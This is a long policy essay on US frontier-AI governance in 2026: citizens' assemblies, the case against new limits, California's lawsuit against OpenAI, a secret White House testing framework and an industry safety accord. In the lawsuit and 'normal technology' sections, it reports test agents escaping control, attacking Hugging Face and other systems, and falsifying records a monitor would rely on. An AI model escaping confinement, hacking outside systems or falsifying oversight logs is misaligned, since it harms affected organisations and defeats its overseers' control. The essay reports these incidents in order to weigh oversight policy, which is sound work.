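No algorithm can correct for something the organizers did not measure. People who work with AI, or who are terrified of it, may be more likely to volunteer regardless of age or education. Organizers can ask about attitudes to AI on the reply form and set a quota for those too. They can also offer pay, childcare and care for elderly relatives, as *Reimagining Democracy for AI* recommends, to help people who could not otherwise give up their weekends.

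### Comments, hearings, referendums and company exercises

Federal agencies already have to consult the public on most new regulations. In this process, called notice and comment, an agency publishes a draft rule and anyone may respond. If the agency ignores a serious objection, a court can strike the rule down, so a good comment can have more legal force than an assembly's recommendation. But commenters are self-selected, and a company can pay lawyers to write a better comment than most citizens could.

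The number of comments can also be overwhelming. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang compared a flood of messages about a popular law to a "denial-of-service attack", in which hackers disable a website by overloading it with traffic. Language models have since made plausible comments almost free to produce.

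Congressional hearings let lawmakers question chief executives under oath, but committee leaders choose the witnesses, who are mostly executives, experts and officials. Ordinary people are more likely to appear as victims than to give their views on how much risk is acceptable.

A referendum comes closest to consent in Locke's sense, because everyone can vote. The Constitution does not provide for national referendums, but about half the states let citizens put proposed laws on the ballot. Voters get a yes-or-no question, often after an expensive campaign, and few have time to study it. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* describes campaigners using AI to draft such measures, collect signatures and persuade voters. An assembly can help by studying the question before the vote, as in Ireland. *Putting the Initiative Back Together* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, proposes using citizens'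 assemblies to restore the promise of direct democracy in the states.

AI companies have run their own exercises, and Landemore's August essay describes several. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a test model on them. In some areas the model gave less biased answers than the company's standard model. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week. OpenAI chose 10 teams from almost 1,000 applicants and paid them to develop ways of gathering public input. Landemore advised that program and thinks it fell far short of what the company could have supported.

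Meta's efforts looked the most like an assembly. In 2022 it gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment on its virtual reality platform. In 2023 and 2024 it held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people, on subjects such as what chatbots should disclose to users.

These exercises are good evidence that large numbers of people can deliberate online about technology. But the companies mostly asked how a product should behave or what people hoped to do with it. Asking whether to build or release the product would have been much riskier for them. The companies also decided what to do with the results. A small internal team at Anthropic wrote the new constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, with input from a few outside experts and from the model.

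Putting members of the public on a company's board would give them real power inside it. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed replacing or supplementing OpenAI's appointed directors with a citizens' assembly, according to Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy. Such a board could stop a release at OpenAI but not at rival companies.

Governments are better placed to ask about limits that apply to everyone. Tang has said that California is using similar methods in Engaged California, a program where residents are deliberating on how to reduce AI's impact on work. It is the closest thing in the United States to the process Landemore wants, but it covers jobs rather than the pace of frontier AI.

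### Whether ordinary people can judge frontier AI

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives assemblies the job of deciding what society values and how much risk it is prepared to bear. Critics say that frontier AI is too technical for randomly chosen people, which would be a good objection if the assembly had to read a model's transcripts or find out why its agents had broken into another company's computers. But technical expertise doesn't confer authority over values. Engineers can estimate how many people will die at a given speed limit, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable for a faster journey.

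With AI, that division of labor is less clear. Traffic engineers have decades of crash records, whereas AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. If one expert tells members that the risk is 10% and another says it is close to zero, members have to decide whom to believe as well as supply the values. Jurors face the same problem when expert witnesses contradict each other, and they manage, though they sometimes get it wrong.

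A sensible assembly could make conditional rules to avoid relying on a single probability estimate. For example, it could bar any company from releasing a model able to break into hospital systems until an outside tester has shown that the company can shut the model down quickly. Experts would then determine whether a particular model met the condition.

Conditional rules would also largely address the complaint that assemblies are slow. According to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay by a supporter of such assemblies, the 150 members of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate met for seven weekends and produced 149 proposals. The convention took about nine months. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, AI now advances as much in nine months as it previously did in eighteen. An assembly that had to approve each model would always be behind, but one that set standing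 rules could finish before the next generation of models arrived and meet annually to revise them.

Even then, deliberation comes before deployment only if someone makes the companies wait. If they keep releasing models while the members are still hearing witnesses, the public will be debating a decision the companies have already made.

### Who sets the question, and who has to listen

Organizers have a lot of influence over an assembly because they write the question, choose the experts and prepare the reading. An assembly asked "How fast should frontier AI advance?" may never discuss whether it should advance at all, and one asked how to prevent extinction may give too little thought to medical treatments that could be lost by limiting AI.

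Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a rival American design that shows how easily public deliberation could go wrong. A representative council of 100 people, serving two-year terms, would select three constitutions for AI models after three months of training on material compiled by AI experts in government and industry. Members could not draft a constitution, only choose from a list prepared by others, including AI companies. The industry's role in their training and the limited list would leave them less freedom than the word "representative" suggests.

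There are decent remedies. Opponents and supporters of limits could each choose half the witnesses, members could call others, and the organizers could publish everything the members read. Two sets of organizers could also each run a panel and compare the conclusions. That would double the cost, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a more fundamental objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). An assembly's members start out resembling the public, but after weeks of study they know things other people don't, and may have changed their minds. Everyone else would have to defer to conclusions they never had the chance to think through. Televising the sessions helps a little, but holding a public vote afterwards helps more because voters can then reject the recommendation.

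The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on selection by lot and deliberation, and should pay more attention to the lasting publics on which democracy depends. This is a fair warning against expecting an assembly to replace ordinary politics. An assembly disbands after its last meeting, while parties, unions and campaign groups can keep pressing a legislature until it acts.

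Experience abroad supports this. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without filter", then immediately rejected three of them. In *Democracy without division*, a skeptical review of Landemore's latest book, the British journalist Rentoul (2026) describes the French assemblies as a failed attempt to get round opposition to fuel taxes, but credits the Irish ones with helping politicians overcome inertia on same-sex marriage and abortion. Irish politicians left the final decision on both questions to the public, by referendum. In British Columbia, an assembly's plan for a new voting system won 57.7% of the vote in a 2005 referendum but failed because the province required 60%.

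In the United States, an assembly with binding power over AI releases would probably be challenged in court. Under the Constitution, the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint anyone who exercises significant federal authority, but assembly members would be chosen by lottery. Congress could avoid this problem by making the assembly advisory and requiring the government to respond to it. A law could require the Commerce Department to ask an assembly how much risk the public will accept, and to publish its reasons whenever it sets a weaker limit than the assembly recommends. Officials would keep the power to block a model.

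## The case against new limits

President Trump does not think frontier AI needs new rules such as bans, licenses or waiting periods. On September 14 he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and Roll Call quoted him adding that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". His administration prefers voluntary arrangements, such as the June order on testing and the accord that company leaders signed in September.

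Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He has since responded to the alarm about safety too, saying, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," as White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. If it was too late to stop, he wanted companies to build a defense against the monster. He also opposed a "one-world governance structure".

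Alarm about AI spread in September after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, partly because the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within the decade. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, said "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He blamed a "fear-mongering playbook", according to Rozen (2026), in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*. He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation, as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. On their podcast, he and his co-hosts called the backlash a possible "psyop" tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI, according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

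Even if Coxon had help, that would be little evidence of whether he was right, since campaigners often coordinate and their warnings are sometimes true. More than 1,100 AI staff had already shown concern by signing the July letter, which asked for a way to slow down.

Sacks has a better point when he asks why companies need Washington's permission to slow down, a question Bolt (2026) set out in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. Companies don't need permission for a short delay, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown. But a six-week delay is poor evidence that a company would slow down for a year while its rivals kept going.

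### What delay costs

At a Politico conference in September, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said Congress should do nothing to "handcuff our country", according to White. Guthrie was thinking largely of China, but delaying a better model also delays the medicines and economic growth it would bring to people at home.

If an AI-designed treatment would save 100,000 lives a year and a safety rule delayed it for 90 days, about 25,000 people would die waiting. Those deaths would be hard to notice. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because newspapers will report it if they approve a dangerous model but not if a patient dies because a useful model came three months late.

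Opponents can cite the history of drug regulation. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that a 1962 law requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, but the American regulator Frances Kelsey kept it off the US market under an older law that required only evidence of safety. The AI bills also deal with safety rather than usefulness, so Peltzman's evidence is less damaging to them than it looks.

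A delay in frontier AI would not always delay a medical treatment by the same amount. Hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models, and a new drug would still need years of clinical trials. A delay may reduce economic growth more directly, since a business could start using a better model the day it came out.

The disagreement is mostly about how likely catastrophe is. Suppose that slowing down for a year would cause a million deaths, an assumption generous to opponents of new limits. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, as long as it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000. Many AI researchers think the danger is far greater than that, though it is less clear how much a year's delay would reduce it. Sacks calls the idea of imminent extinction a "hoax"; if he is right, the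 benefit of a delay would be about zero.

People should be uneasy about arguments that multiply a probability of catastrophe by eight billion lives, because almost any made-up probability will then justify almost any delay. Supporters of limits need evidence that a particular rule would reduce the danger, and there is still little of it.

### Rules that fit the wrong technology

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft mostly covered particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before passing it. Thresholds based on training compute have had a similar problem, because since late 2024 companies have also improved results by letting models reason for longer before answering, which happens after training.

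Sacks accepts that the federal government could regulate AI, but he said at the Politico conference that officials must make sure "the 'something' that we do actually makes sense". This is a sound argument against writing technical details into a statute, but a weaker one against a law that sets a broad duty and lets an agency revise the details. Congress could also give a rule an expiry date, so lawmakers would have to defend it again.

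Companies can't plan around a standard that flexible, because officials may rewrite it every year, and an agency with broad discretion has more room to make bad rules. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, told the same conference that it is good for businesses "to know what the rules of the road are". Businesses would also like the rules to stay up to date, but AI rules probably can't be both clear and current.

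### Small companies, open models and regulatory capture

Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. If complying with a rule costs $10 million a year in testing, audits and legal fees, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million spends 20%. The large company might welcome the rule because it keeps smaller competitors out of the market.

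In his classic 1971 account, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies each have much to gain from a favorable rule, so they hire experts and lobbyists, while each member of the public loses only a little and rarely has a reason to fight. Economists call the result regulatory capture. It requires no dishonesty, because officials who depend on an industry for information often come to see problems as the industry does. Guthrie correctly said of the search for a federal approach that "you really can't do it without members of the industry", but capture starts with that dependence.

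Open models strengthen the suspicion that leading AI companies support limits to hold back competitors. Developers who publish a model's weights let anyone run it, often for much less than the leading companies charge. A law that required developers to be able to shut a model down would in effect forbid publishing the weights of any model it covered. Supporters of limits might want that for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would also remove some of the cheapest competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic.

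This charge comes from the left as well as from Sacks. Wright (2026), in *A Reminder From Lina Khan*, reports that Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote in September that the companies seemed to want "a cartel of billionaire AI companies" and urged "deep skepticism" of any attempt to get around antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they also propose a structure for safety talks. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic want to slow down because they are investing so much. That explanation fits Anthropic less well, since it had just recorded two profitable quarters.

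Trump asks why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies, while Sacks suspects that the alarm serves their interests. They can't both be right about the same rule, so it makes more sense to examine the rules than the motives. A law shaped by large companies for their own benefit would probably shield them from lawsuits, override stricter state laws and impose its costs on start-ups. California's law and the July version of FRONTIER instead put their heaviest duties on the largest developers. An antitrust exemption deserves more suspicion, because companies allowed to agree to slow down can also find ways to agree on prices.

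Opponents of new limits have financial interests, as Amodei does, so their objections deserve as close a reading as his proposals. Venture capitalists such as Sacks make money when young AI companies grow quickly, and Nvidia makes money when anyone builds a data center. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was on stage at a conference run by Sacks's podcast when Trump phoned in and called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax".

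### A government that can block models

People increasingly use AI to write, study and argue, so an official who can block a model can influence what people are able to say and learn. A president could delay a model because its maker had criticized him, or because it gave answers he disliked. He could also keep the most powerful models for the government. A few people with sole control of a very capable AI might be nearly as dangerous as an AI that escaped human control, which is what supporters of limits worry about.

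Security rules have made people less secure before. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, so American companies built deliberately weak versions for foreign customers. Support for the weak versions stayed in software long after the government relaxed the rules. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers into using them.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, pointed out in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) that the agency's current chair has said Trump alone decides what it does. Her remark unintentionally strengthens the objection, because even if Congress gave a new regulator more independence by law, this president or a later one might ignore it.

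The government can still put pressure on AI companies without a new law. In October the White House demanded incident reports from them without citing any statute. A company has no obvious way to appeal that kind of pressure. A statute could limit the grounds for blocking a model and let a judge review the decision, which might leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have now.

Leaving the decision to companies also concentrates power. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticizes technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. The objection to blocking powers is a good reason to make them narrow and easy to challenge in court, but it would be a reason to have none only if companies could be trusted with the same decisions.

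### California's suit against OpenAI

Trump and Sacks say that the law already covers harm from AI. Sacks said in September that developers would be "liable" if problems arose. The prospect of liability also gives a company a reason to prevent accidents, and the company usually knows better than any official which precautions are worth the money.

California is now testing the idea. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His main allegations, in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, are that OpenAI:

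- tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, after deliberately removing protections that it uses in its public products;
- missed or ignored signs, weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it;
- assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control, while breaking its own internal policies;
- answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

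Bonta also describes attacks on other targets, including foreign government health databases. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His point about other labs is a weak legal defense but a good argument for a general rule, because a judgment against one lab won't fix the problem if every lab has it.

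Bonta relies on two old parts of state law. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he applies it to both OpenAI's conduct and its statements about safety. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Courts have traditionally used it against problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers, and Bonta argues that unsafe AI experiments endanger everyone who depends on an internet-connected computer.

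If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices and remove the danger. The order might, for instance, require better-isolated test environments or an outside monitor. The judge could also make OpenAI return improperly obtained money and give up profits from the violations. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The last row in this table uses an invented number of people.

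| What counts as one violation | Violations | Penalty for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each Californian who read a misleading promise | 1 million | $5 billion |

The first two penalties would barely affect OpenAI. The third is plausible. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted the company's deceptive communications one by one. OpenAI may therefore face a larger penalty for what it told the public than for losing control of its agents.

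Through the suit, Bonta can also demand documents and question employees under oath, which could reveal what METR's visit did not, including whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. But he served his subpoena on September 30, more than two months after the attack, and says he still lacks a full account of the incidents. A standing duty to report them would have given him one without a lawsuit.

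### What liability cannot do

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, so there may be little damage to compensate. But a near miss can reveal a danger far greater than the damage it does. Ordinary liability depends on the damage, and a company that gets lucky several times may conclude that its precautions are good enough. Bonta's request for a court order is meant to address the continuing danger, but he could make it only after something had gone wrong.

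Courts are also slow. In 2000, local governments in California sued paint makers, also claiming a public nuisance, over lead paint. The case ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. A judge can act faster by issuing a temporary order, but would first need convincing evidence about a technology that changes every few months.

The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that liability works better than regulation when companies know much more than the government about the risks they create. Regulation works better when the harm could exceed what a company can pay, or when the company might never be sued. Frontier AI has all of these features. Liability is a sensible way to handle a model that damages another company's computers, but it would not work for one that might kill millions of people.

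### Lina Khan and the FTC

Khan agrees with Trump that existing law is powerful, but she wants the government to use it. She wrote in September that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books" and that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products. *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026) is an interview with her about an essay whose title ends with "Use Them."

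Khan's most original suggestion concerns the race among AI companies. The FTC can act against "unfair methods of competition", and she cites a 1934 Supreme Court case, *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.* Keppel sold children penny candy with coins hidden in a few pieces. Rivals who thought this kind of gambling was wrong had to copy it or lose business, and the Court let the FTC stop it. Khan argues that an AI company may break the same rule if it does something dangerous knowing that its rivals may feel forced to follow, which is close to the problem Amodei wants Congress to solve.

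Relying on a case about candy would be bold, and the FTC would have to show which behavior was dangerous. For a first offense, the agency can usually only order a company to stop, then seek penalties if the company disobeys. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away its main way of recovering money for consumers.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object to this approach. Programmers who take shortcuts to release software quickly build up "technical debt", which makes every later change harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart think the government builds up a similar debt when it stretches laws written for other industries to cover new technology, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency. Their argument also weakens the complaint that new rules will be written for the wrong technology, because the old rules fit new technology even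 worse.

Khan does not think existing law is enough either. The FTC opened an investigation into several AI companies in September, but she said people should take it "with a huge grain of salt" because of Trump's control over the agency. She wants Congress to pass new laws, as it did for railroads, medicines and nuclear power. Opponents of new limits can quote her on what the law already forbids, but she does not share the view that Congress should do nothing.

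### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing AI hype, want accountability but doubt that the government should plan around superintelligence. They explained why in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained tools, and they object to treating it as "a separate species". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that normal technology need not be mundane or predictable.

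Narayanan and Kapoor separate what a model can do from how quickly people put it to use. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are costly, which would give institutions time to adapt. They also think people can control an AI system without making its motives trustworthy, for example by limiting its access and monitoring what it does.

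"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. It warns that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, confining powerful models to a few companies would reduce competition and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security.

The July attack was a hard test for this view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a position between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They observe that safety researchers have largely treated such incidents as an alignment crisis that will worsen as agents learn to reason covertly. A security engineer would be more likely to ask why the agents could reach the internet at all. Bonta takes much the same view, dismissing "science fiction fantasies"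 of rogue AI and calling the attack foreseeable.

The facts of the attack support both readings. Better isolation would probably have stopped it, and the agents did not need superhuman intelligence to use exposed login credentials. But they found ways around the controls OpenAI did have, and some learned to falsify the records a monitor would rely on, so such controls have to improve as fast as the models do.

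Slow adoption also offers less protection inside an AI company. A hospital may take years to trust a new model, but the company that built it can use it in research the same week. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes it riskier to assume that institutions will have decades to adapt. The estimate doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because better models don't automatically bring power over the outside world.

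Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, is more dismissive. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he says that "we have no idea how to create such machines" and calls recursive self-improvement a rhetorical crutch. He wrote before METR estimated that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's current speed-up. That estimate is evidence that AI-driven research is more than rhetoric, though it doesn't prove that such research will lead to superintelligence. Newport still thinks the companies can do harm by pursuing superintelligence.

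### Putting present harms first

Other critics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Sinha (2026) complains in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety fears "completely hijacked" the debate in September. He thinks this has happened about once a year since the 2023 open letter. He argues that both the panic and the hype make AI seem like an almost mythical being, which misdirects public concern and derails regulation.

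Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks. The Florida Attorney General's Office described the suit as the first such case by a state in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. By November, at least eight states were suing over harm from the company's chatbots, Boone reported. They allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the model.

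Some measures would help with both kinds of danger. Attorneys general from 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Investigators of chatbot deaths need internal records just as badly. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said it was "too easy" to blame an agent and conclude that no one is responsible, a point that applies equally to both dangers.

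Congress has limited time, and a law about catastrophe can fail to address ordinary harm. A growth limit or a test for hacking skills would do nothing for a teenager whose chatbot encourages him to hurt himself. Sinha's complaint therefore supports broadening the federal bills more than rejecting them, since the people harmed by today's chatbots would gain nothing if Congress left the next generation of models unchecked.

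## The White House accord and the unpublished testing framework

Since June, the Trump administration has drawn up two sets of terms for frontier AI companies. Trump posted online the accord that six company leaders signed in September, but the administration has kept secret its framework for testing models before release. The framework is the closest thing the country has to a federal release process, and withholding what people need to judge a policy is one sign that a government is resisting debate.

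### The August framework

Trump's June order directed the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to set up a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber skills, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. On August 3 a White House official said the framework was finished. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House wouldn't say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day officials went over it with industry. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the talks, that only participating companies would get the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released the text. In October the White House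 again refused to release it.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day government review before release, a model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

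Open models fall outside the framework, although nobody can recall them after release. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That makes some sense, because a test of an early version soon goes out of date. But reviews timed to release would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to sell it.

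OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia sent people to discuss the framework, and the first three had already sent joint comments on a draft, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anyone could have commented on an ordinary regulation, and smaller AI companies were unhappy about being left out. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that critics feared Washington was "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race".

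The fear is reasonable, because a company that knows the terms months in advance can plan its launch around them. The harm to most small companies is probably limited for now, since their models are not advanced enough to need a review. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the framework published. Londoño (2026), of the free-market Cato Institute, has also criticized the secrecy. All of these critics want the rules made public, although they disagree about how much the government should regulate AI.

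### The government's reasons for secrecy

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit founded by former Obama administration lawyers, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has played companies off against one another before and should not get the public's "blind trust". Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reports the allegation that the framework could hide corruption. Nobody has produced evidence of corruption, though secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

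The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the government soon handed over 132 pages. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found that they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30 the government identified 30 matching records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list.

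| Withheld record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; legal privileges |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Legal privileges |
| 28 messages to AI companies about "trusted partners" | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

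The government's main reason for withholding the framework is that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This is persuasive for the tests themselves, because a published hacking test would give attackers ideas, and a company could train its model to score just below the threshold. But the national security exemption protects only properly classified information, and Axios reported in August that the benchmarks and the threshold were classified but the framework itself was not. If that report was correct, the government will have to explain what has changed since, or which parts of the framework it is referring to.

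Congress passed the 2015 law so companies could warn the government about cyber threats without the information becoming public. That is a good reason to withhold a company's customer list, but a weaker reason to withhold terms the government wrote.

The legal privileges mostly protect candid advice to the president and discussion before a decision. The framework is a finished document, and officials have shown it to companies. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to let agencies use this exemption to withhold "secret law", meaning the rules they actually apply. Government lawyers can argue that a voluntary framework is not law. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

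The government maintains that it cannot safely release any part of the seven pages, but an agency can keep a test secret and still publish the rules around it. The Internal Revenue Service does not reveal the formula it uses to pick tax returns for audit, but anyone can read the tax code. The White House could likewise publish which kinds of model it reviews, who makes the decision and how a company can object, and black out the technical threshold.

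Officials may believe that. They may also think that companies share more when the terms are private. But the public needs to know what the system is to decide whether Congress should replace it with a stricter one. A state legislator considering a testing law can't tell whether it would duplicate the federal review. The government is withholding more than the security argument has so far justified.

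### Whether a release needs approval

Protect Democracy claims that the executive branch now decides which companies may release models and which customers may use them. The evidence is stronger for the claim about customers. According to the government's list, the 28 withheld messages identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. Officials took the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. The earliest record dates from June 25, five weeks before the framework, so the government was clearing customers before it had finished its rules.

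Forlini (2026) pointed out in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the June order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. No public record shows officials refusing a general release under the framework. The Next Web nevertheless called the combination of secret thresholds and a 30-day preview "a de facto gating mechanism".

That description fits what happened to Anthropic better than it fits the order. In the spring, the White House opposed the company's plan to share Mythos Preview with 70 organizations beyond the 50 that already had it. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) describes a stronger intervention, in which the government placed export controls on a later model, Mythos 5, restored access for unnamed partners, and lifted the controls on June 30. Export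 controls are legally binding, so a company that declines a voluntary review knows that the government has other ways to stop it.

A company does not need formal approval to release a model, but a company with a very capable model would take a serious risk by ignoring the government's wishes. The licensing system in the MONITOR Act would at least make the requirement explicit. Under the present arrangement, a company that was turned down might not know which rule it had broken, or whether a rule existed.

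### The accord of September 29

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of protection:

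1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the other three and make sure the company acts on them.

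The accord's first layer applies during training as well as deployment, so a company would have to monitor a research model even if it never planned to release it. On this point the accord covers more than the framework. Three of the six companies had already disclosed that their models had broken out of tests.

Public companies check their accounts similarly, through managers' controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. After Enron collapsed, Congress strengthened that system in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, and a federally supervised board inspects the auditors. The accord has the same four layers, but they are not backed by law. Each company chooses its own auditor and does not have to publish the findings. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors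 who are supposed to oversee the company's safety.

Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories, although Microsoft took part in the August meeting on the framework. Both companies develop their own models, and the accord places no duties on anyone who did not sign.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord creates no new legal requirements. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law but did not say when. Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" and seemed to regard the job as done.

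### The December deadlines

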